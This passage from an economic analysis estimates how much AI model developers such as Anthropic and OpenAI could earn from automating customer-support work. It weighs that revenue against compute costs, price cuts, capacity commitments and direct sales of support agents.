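| Share of US support wages avoided | Wages avoided a year | Developers get 2 cents per dollar | Developers get 5 cents | Developers get 20 cents |
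|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10.9 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 30% | $32.8 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.6 billion | $6.6 billion |
| 50% | $54.6 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $10.9 billion |

The AI support agent in the earlier staffing example achieved a 30% reduction, which is much larger than any fall that employment records show so far. At 2 cents per dollar, all developers would together receive about $660 million a year from a reduction of that size, or 0.6% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue.

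If Anthropic had won all of that business at its usual gross margin, its quarterly revenue would have risen by $164 million and its operating result by $139 million, assuming no other costs. Its third-quarter operating margin would have been −2.5% instead of −3.3%. If OpenAI had won the business on the same terms, its margin would have improved from −109% to −106%, and it would still have lost almost $10.8 billion in three months.

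The estimate includes only American wages, without benefits or overheads. Cavell counts 15.3 million contact-centre workers worldwide, which leaves about 12.5 million outside the United States. If those workers cost an average of $10,000 a year each, which is a guess, including them raises the total to about $235 billion and roughly doubles every figure in the table. Cheap AI could also lead companies to answer many more questions than workers did, and a developer would charge for those extra contacts even though they replaced no wages.

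On the other hand, outside developers will earn nothing from some of this work. Companies may run freely available models themselves, and Google and the Chinese developers will compete for the rest. The figure in the bottom right corner of the table would be significant for any developer, but reaching it would require AI to replace half of American support work and developers to keep ten times as much of the money as in the worked example.

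### What affects developers' margins more

Small changes in model prices can outweigh all the support revenue in the 2-cent column. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is nearly as much as all developers together would earn in a year from automating 30% of American support work at 2 cents per dollar. If customers had used Claude just as much at the old prices, Anthropic would have had no operating loss in the third quarter. But they would probably have used it less, and some would have gone to OpenAI, which was also cutting its prices aggressively.

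The price of computing affects developers' margins even more. If Anthropic had paid 20% less for its $5.0 billion of short-term computing, it would have saved $1 billion in the quarter. It expects to replace that computing with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open.

Efficiency also depends on how fully a developer uses its computers. The computers must read a model's parameters from memory for each token it generates, but one reading can serve many customers at once. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) explains that a developer's real costs therefore depend on this usage, and that a price cut without better hardware or fuller use reduces its gross margin. Live customer support is harder to shift to idle computers than some other work, because a customer who asks a question at noon won't wait until midnight for a reply. Developers can offer discounts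 for work that can wait, such as sorting last month's complaints.

Unused capacity is a larger risk than inefficient use. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Tully found that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in its main infrastructure deals. Sacra puts the amount due in the 12 months after September at $69.8 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic's customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases, and many can reduce their use or leave at short notice.

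A developer that reserves $10 billion of computing and uses 80% of it pays 25% more for each unit it uses than if it had used everything. Support contracts could help its margin by using computers that would otherwise be idle, since even a low price would exceed the small extra cost. Any other steady work would help in the same way, whether or not a support worker lost a job.

Training is the largest expense that separates gross margin from operating margin, and its cost depends little on the number of support contacts. A developer could increase its operating profit at once by training fewer models, but its existing models would soon fall behind its competitors'. If competition forces it to spend every extra dollar of gross profit on the next model, support revenue could grow for years without raising its operating margin.

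Anthropic's margin also depends on its mix of products. Long coding tasks on Fable 5.1 bring in five times as much per token as work on Sonnet 5.5. We don't know which model earns the higher margin, since the more expensive one presumably also costs more to run. But shifting even a few percent of revenue between the two could easily affect Anthropic's overall margin more than the whole support business does. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5–7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its rules. Removing those customers could cost it more revenue than replacing support workers is likely to bring in.

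### How developers could keep more of the savings

The estimate could be far too low if developers start competing with support-software sellers instead of supplying them. Anthropic already sells Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs AI agents for customers and costs 8 cents per hour of active use on top of token charges. It has also entered the legal software market with Claude for Legal. Dina reports that a bigger push into AI agents helped OpenAI's third-quarter revenue.

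A model developer could make more money per contact by selling AI support agents directly. Suppose it charges a company that sells such agents 10 cents for a contact that costs 1.5 cents to serve, so it makes 8.5 cents. If it instead sells the finished agent itself for $1 per resolution and also spends 40 cents on engineers, hosting and phone lines, it makes 58.5 cents, almost seven times as much, although its gross margin falls from 85% to about 59%.

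At that profit, replacing half of American support wages would add about $1.6 billion to a developer's quarterly operating result. That would have turned Anthropic's third-quarter loss of $567 million into a profit of about $1 billion. So support could become important to a developer's finances if one company won most of the market and prices stayed near $1.

Neither condition looks easy to meet. HubSpot already charges 50 cents. A developer that sells support software also competes with its own customers. The contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Claude for Legal entered its market, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Sierra or Salesforce could do the same. A developer would also need many engineers to connect its software to buyers' old booking systems, and better models may not give it much advantage there.

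Developers could also raise their prices. In the worked example, the model accounts for 10 cents of each dollar the buyer spends, so doubling its price would raise the buyer's bill by at most 10%. Few buyers would go back to human workers over that, and the developer would keep almost all of the extra money because its costs wouldn't change. A May headline from The Information, *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost*, suggests that some customers have accepted higher costs.

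I find this argument convincing for difficult contacts, but not for routine ones. A 14-minute contact costs an American company about $7.72 in wages, so if only the best models can resolve it, their developers can charge a lot. For a question about a late parcel, developers can't charge much more than a competing model costs, which is far less than a worker's wage. Sellers of support software can switch to a cheaper model, as Intercom did.
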